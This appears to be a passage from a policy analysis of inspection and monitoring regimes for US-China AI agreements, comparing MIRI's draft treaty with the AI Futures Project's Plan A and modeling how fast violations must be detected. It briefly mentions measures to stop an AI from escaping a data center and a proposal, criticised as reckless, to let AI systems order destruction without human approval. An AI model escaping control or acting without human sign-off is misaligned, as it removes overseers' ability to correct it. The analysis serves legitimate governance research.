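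Their test relied on software on the operator's own machines to count the traffic, with no physical enforcement, and the researchers call it "trivially spoofable." Even with a physical limit, the operator could add fast cables after a visit. Suppose a site with 10,000 chips needs one extra cable per chip, and 50 workers take two minutes per cable. They could install or remove all the cables in under seven hours. That is too long to hide them on two hours' notice but easily done with five days' notice, so inspectors would also want seals on the empty sockets.

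The limit would make honest operators less efficient. MIRI notes that data centers often use one large group of chips to process a question and another to generate the answer, with a fast link between them. Operators would have to fit both stages into one group or negotiate for a larger group. They would also have to rewire the site if the agreement later allowed training there.

### Prototypes in 2026

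On July 28, 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Perrigo's TIME article, *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026), describes a small group of engineers working on the technology. But the field is growing, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could check claims about AI systems, with sessions on analog sensors and repeating computations.

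Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has also built a prototype that limits traffic from individual server trays. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment inside a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. The field most needs this kind of test, because few published methods have been attacked by people who didn't help design them.

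| Tool | State in late 2026 | Time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | In daily use at nuclear plants | Available now |
| Power meter to check that a site is off | Ordinary equipment | Available now |
| Power meter to recognize training | Tested on single chips and in simulation | No published estimate; needs trials at a real site |
| Software that counts traffic | Tested on four chips | A few weeks of engineering, but the operator can falsify it |
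| Physical limits on links | Early prototypes | No published estimate |
| Taps with repeated computation | Pilot on one rack | The design aims for weeks or months to deploy, once the parts work |
| Enclosures and jammers | Design on paper | No published estimate |

The target of weeks or months is the designer's requirement for the system, not a forecast. Harack and colleagues are more cautious, estimating five years of serious effort for rules on data center computation. A large government program could probably finish sooner, since most of the parts are already on sale, but engineers would still need time to learn how often the system raises false alarms in normal use.

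Some have called for a fully verifiable data center, which would address this by putting all the pieces into one working building. Unlike a bench test with four chips, such a site could show whether the regular power swings of a real training run are still detectable at the main meter after passing through transformers and batteries, and whether 25 repairs a day make seals unmanageable.

For now, the available tools can confirm that a data center stays off, but not what a busy one is doing. David (in Somerville) says better verification would let the data centers turn back on.

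## Two proposed AI agreements and their inspection rules

Two groups have written detailed plans for an agreement between the United States and China, and neither plan relies mainly on inspection visits. Both groups had to decide what to do about data centers that are running work nobody can yet check. MIRI published its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would hold training below a fixed limit, possibly for decades, and switch off chips whose use inspectors can't verify. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It would let AI advance for several years in data centers that both countries monitor, and then pause AI development.

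### MIRI's rules for chips and training

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body would run the monitoring, and either country could veto its decisions.

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would file a register of the chips, with their locations, serial numbers and network links, and update it every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. These rules make it hard to move chips secretly, but an operator could still move a training run by sending a checkpoint to another declared site. The register would stay correct because no chips had moved.

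MIRI wants inspectors to reach the largest clusters first, because those could break the training limit soonest. The table compares the time a cluster would need to perform 10²⁴ operations with MIRI's target time for bringing it under monitoring.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Target for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
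| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The times are short because MIRI assumes the chips use a fast 8-bit number format and reach half their peak speed. The schedule is sensible, but it doesn't quite fit the treaty's text. MIRI expects the smallest covered clusters to take up to two years to find, while the treaty gives countries 120 days to declare even these.

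The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. It also bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that already exist when the treaty starts. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are "physically present at the training facility." The inspectors would first examine the code and data. The technical body could later demand checkpoints or order the run to pause.

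Countries would also accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at declared clusters. The methods could include resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and rerunning declared work. If the technical body decides these methods can't rule out forbidden training, the operator must power off the hardware, and inspectors or instruments must keep checking that it stays off. With the tools available in late 2026, many large sites would probably start out switched off.

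Under the draft, foreign inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, and rely more on automated monitoring there. This concession would make the treaty easier to sign, but it is risky because a government planning a covert training run would probably choose one of those sites.

### Who may demand a challenge inspection

Any country in the treaty could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities, but the Executive Council would have to approve the request by consensus. The host country would then have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Council calling for the inspection. Inspectors could make at most 20 such visits a year in any one country, and both the requesting country and the inspected country would have to approve the team.

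MIRI modeled its inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but access within 24 hours is much faster than the five days the convention allows at an undeclared site. MIRI's voting rule is far weaker. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would each have to consent to an inspection of its own territory. The procedure would therefore work against other countries but could fail between the two that most need to check on each other. Negotiators could fix this by denying the accused country a vote, since the limit of 20 visits already discourages frivolous requests.

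A suspect on the Council would also have more than 24 hours' warning, because it would hear the accusation before the Council decided. If the accuser had first used the treaty's ordinary complaint procedure, the suspect would have had another five days to explain itself.

During the 24 hours, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches would close a gap in the chemical rules, because officials could find a hard drive in a coat pocket. But the draft doesn't forbid the operator from switching computing jobs or sending files. The operator could send out a 14-terabyte checkpoint within the day over a connection of about 1.3 gigabits per second.

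A challenge inspection would therefore probably miss a paused run, but it could work well for finding undeclared chips. To remove 10,000 chips in 24 hours, workers would have to take out a server every 69 seconds and get each one past the officials at the gate.

### Inspectors who stay

MIRI cites several precedents for keeping inspectors at a site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. American meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are there.

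An operator can pause a training run for a four-day inspection and resume it afterward, but if inspectors were stationed at the site permanently, it would have to abandon the run to hide it this way. Resident inspectors could also investigate a broken seal or an unexplained repair the same day. They would still need instruments to tell training from inference.

A permanent presence can require about as many inspectors as frequent visits. If each inspector works 220 eight-hour shifts a year, keeping two on duty around the clock takes ten people per site, or 500 for 50 sites. Monthly four-day visits by teams of ten would need about 490. Two people might be too few for a site with 100,000 chips, but they would know the building and have no travel to arrange.

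Inspections under an AI treaty would be harder to accept politically than American nuclear or meat inspections. Those inspectors work for the same government that regulates the companies, whereas an AI treaty would put Chinese officials in American data centers and American officials in Chinese ones. The INF Treaty did allow foreign inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them, but they couldn't enter the factories. A data center agreement would have to allow much more access, because a checkpoint can be sent out over a network.

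### Plan A's audited sites

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction." According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries in the scenario reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers called *whitesites*. Companies could keep training models there, up to a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same rate.

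Auditors from each country could inspect the other's whitesites. They would mainly check that the monitoring equipment was in place and that nobody had tampered with it, while the equipment tracked what the chips were doing. Other auditors would work in the chip factories and check that new chips went to whitesites. Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready.

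The project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, using power consumption to find the largest sites and sales records to find the rest. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted. If each chip ran at 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over two hours, and 10²⁶ in about ten days.

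Plan A can tolerate this better than MIRI's treaty could, because its declared sites would keep advancing and would have far more computing power than any hidden project. Plan A calculates that a country using only its hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. MIRI rejects this reasoning and argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. The disagreement follows from what each agreement limits. MIRI's treaty would stop every lawful developer at 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster that used a hundred times as many would be well ahead of everyone else.

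*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research group Forethought, describes how Plan A would also let each country shut down the other's data centers. The United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep working. China's data centers would be in Canada and would need messages from the United States. If either country detected a violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centers.

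Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A mainly makes each country's training visible and leaves the two governments to bargain over what to ban, so there may be little to enforce. If so, an auditor might discover a new training method without being able to call it a violation. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations is crude, but an inspector can compare a run with it. Plan A's ceiling on capabilities would be harder to apply because the developer has to train a model before anyone can test what it can do.

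### What a pause would gain under each plan

Under either plan, an operator who paused a covert run at a declared site would gain little if the monitoring worked, because the instruments would already have recorded the run. The plans differ more in what happens if the monitoring is inadequate.

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main check at declared sites | Permanent monitoring by inspectors, instruments or both | Permanent monitoring by instruments, which auditors check |
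| Role of visits | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country | Audits of whitesites and chip factories |
| If monitoring isn't good enough | The operator powers off the chips | The plan depends on having working monitors |
| If someone finds a violation | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, as a last resort, military action | The other country cuts off the chips and destroys the data centers |

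MIRI's rule is safer while monitoring technology is immature. A training run can't progress on chips that are powered off, and checking that a building's chips stay off takes only an ordinary power meter and a guard. But owners would lose the use of their chips until better monitors were available.

Plan A deals better with a run that moves. Whitesites' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. Alexander presents these measures as a way to stop an AI from escaping, but they would also stop an operator from sending out a checkpoint. MIRI's draft also lets the technical body restrict a data center's network connections, but doesn't require it to.

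Neither plan's monitoring would cover a training run on undeclared chips. The operator could train without pausing until another country's intelligence agency or an informant exposed the site.

### A detection deadline that keeps getting shorter

The time available for finding a violation may shrink during a long pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that have stopped advancing their AI, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower then secretly starts again, and Gan asks how long it would take to catch up, since the leader has to discover the violation and respond before then.

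The follower progresses through its own research, at a rate a, and by learning from the leader. Learning closes a share δ of the remaining gap G each month. If a stays constant, the catch-up time in months is

T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

A follower learns from the leader more slowly as the gap closes, so a follower that is six months behind needs about 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project.

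During the pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. This growth raises a. In the simple formula, one doubling of a cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and a second cuts it to 5.1. Gan's full model, in which better AI also speeds up research, gives a catch-up time of 8.61 months after one year of pausing and 5.74 after two.

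A fixed detection target would therefore fail. Suppose the target is to find any violation within 12 months, which is just fast enough when the pause begins. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the target, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month earlier.

### Why month 18.9 matters in the model

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. Each scores 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 if both race. Monitoring discovers a cheater at random, on average m times a month. If the discovery comes in time, the other country restarts its own program and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

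m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ T = 0.383 ÷ T

A shorter catch-up time thus requires more monitoring, but neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At the price Gan assumes, that limits m to 0.0556 a month. Both conditions can hold only while the catch-up time T is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months. T falls to this threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

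After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If both countries also committed to the same safety research, and could verify it, the agreement would last until month 25.5. All these dates come well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause.

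Month 18.9 isn't a forecast, because Gan says there is no evidence for setting some of the values behind the scores, and the other national values are only illustrative. The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage just by overtaking a paused leader. But in one of Gan's simulations, the leader still reaches the final milestone first after a 36-month pause, even though the follower cheats throughout. The more general result, that inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on if chips keep accumulating, is easier to believe.

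MIRI's draft could slow this process by banning research into better training methods and chips, and by allowing the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

### How often inspectors would have to visit

Gan's model can be turned into a schedule of random visits. The table assumes that each visit has an independent 10 percent chance of finding evidence, as in the earlier calculations, and that the other country can respond at once.

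| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Visits needed to make cheating unprofitable | Visits needed for a 90 percent chance of finding it in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | Every 95 days | Every 16 days |
| 12 | 8.61 months | Every 68 days | Every 11 days |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | Every 55 days | Every 9 days |
| 24 | 5.74 months | Every 46 days | Every 8 days |

The third column seems manageable, though it leaves a cheater with a 68 percent chance of success. The 32 percent chance of failure is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan's model does. A government that feared a catastrophe would want something closer to the last column, which in practice means resident inspectors.

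Any delay in responding makes the inspection schedule tighter. If the leader needs a month to restart its program, that month takes up 8 percent of the available time at the start of the pause and 17 percent after two years. Closely matched rivals also have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months. To have a 90 percent chance of finding its run in time, inspectors would have to visit every six days from the beginning.

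### When a few days may be too long

Forethought argues that Plan A could leave far less time than this. It is concerned about an *intelligence explosion*, in which each improved AI system helps build the next one faster. Plan A would hold back improvements in software while the world's stock of chips grew about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought argues that these chips would make an explosion much faster if the deal broke down.

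The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would take a year without the extra chips would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (365 ÷ 5² days) and 14 hours in 2040 (365 ÷ 5⁴ days). A cheater might finish before being caught if detection took several days. Plan A would also make companies publish new algorithms, even if nobody was allowed to use them, and a cheater could use those too.

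These figures depend heavily on how much extra chips speed up research. If research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, as Gan's model assumes, the same explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040. Both are several times longer than the earlier figures, but still too short for most inspections. Under MIRI's challenge procedure, getting access alone could take a day after the Council had agreed to the inspection.

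How much Plan A's extra chips matter depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Forethought accepts that if an intelligence explosion were already almost certain to cause human extinction, a faster one could not make things much worse. It worries more that the extra chips could cause an explosion that a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented.

In a 14-hour explosion, the operator would not need to pause, because it could finish before anyone asked to visit. Only instruments that monitor continuously could catch it, and someone would have to act on their readings within hours. Forethought doubts that governments would act that quickly. A government that destroyed a rival's data centers could provoke the rival to destroy its own in return, and the damage might extend to chip factories and much of the economy, so a president might reasonably want several days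 to decide.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction without human approval. This seems reckless with anything like today's monitors. The power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues gave false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods, which would be about three a day at an honest site. Withholding the "continue" messages is a better automatic response because it is reversible, but it would work only if the chips couldn't run without the messages.

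Forethought also worries that the cheater would copy its new model out of the data center before the other side destroyed it. The cheater would have to get around the monitors and the whitesites' searches and slow connections, but a government that had already compromised the monitors might succeed.

Plan A was written with this problem in mind. According to Forethought, that is why the plan centers on the shutdown threat. Forethought would rather stop building chips and data centers first and let AI improve slowly through software, so that there is less hardware to fuel a rapid advance later. When discussing the plan's launch, the AI Futures Project was somewhat open to slower alternatives. One author said that Plan S, which aims for a delay of more than 25 years, "might even be better than Plan A."

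A drawback of limiting the number of chips is that inspectors would need to find smaller violations, though they would have more time to respond to each one. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a cheater little advantage over declared sites with hundreds of millions of chips, but a large advantage if those sites had shut down.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

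MIRI sketches six stages for international cooperation on AI. The dialogue and incident channel belong to the first two, which consist of declarations, secure communications and voluntary exchanges of information. In the third stage, the two countries would begin testing ways to verify chip use, and treaty inspections would start in the fourth.

The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. They could give the US government a much better view of its own companies, but China would have no right to send its own evaluators or see what the American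 ones found.

Neither the dialogue nor the bill is an inspection treaty, and neither gives one country the right to enter another's data centers.
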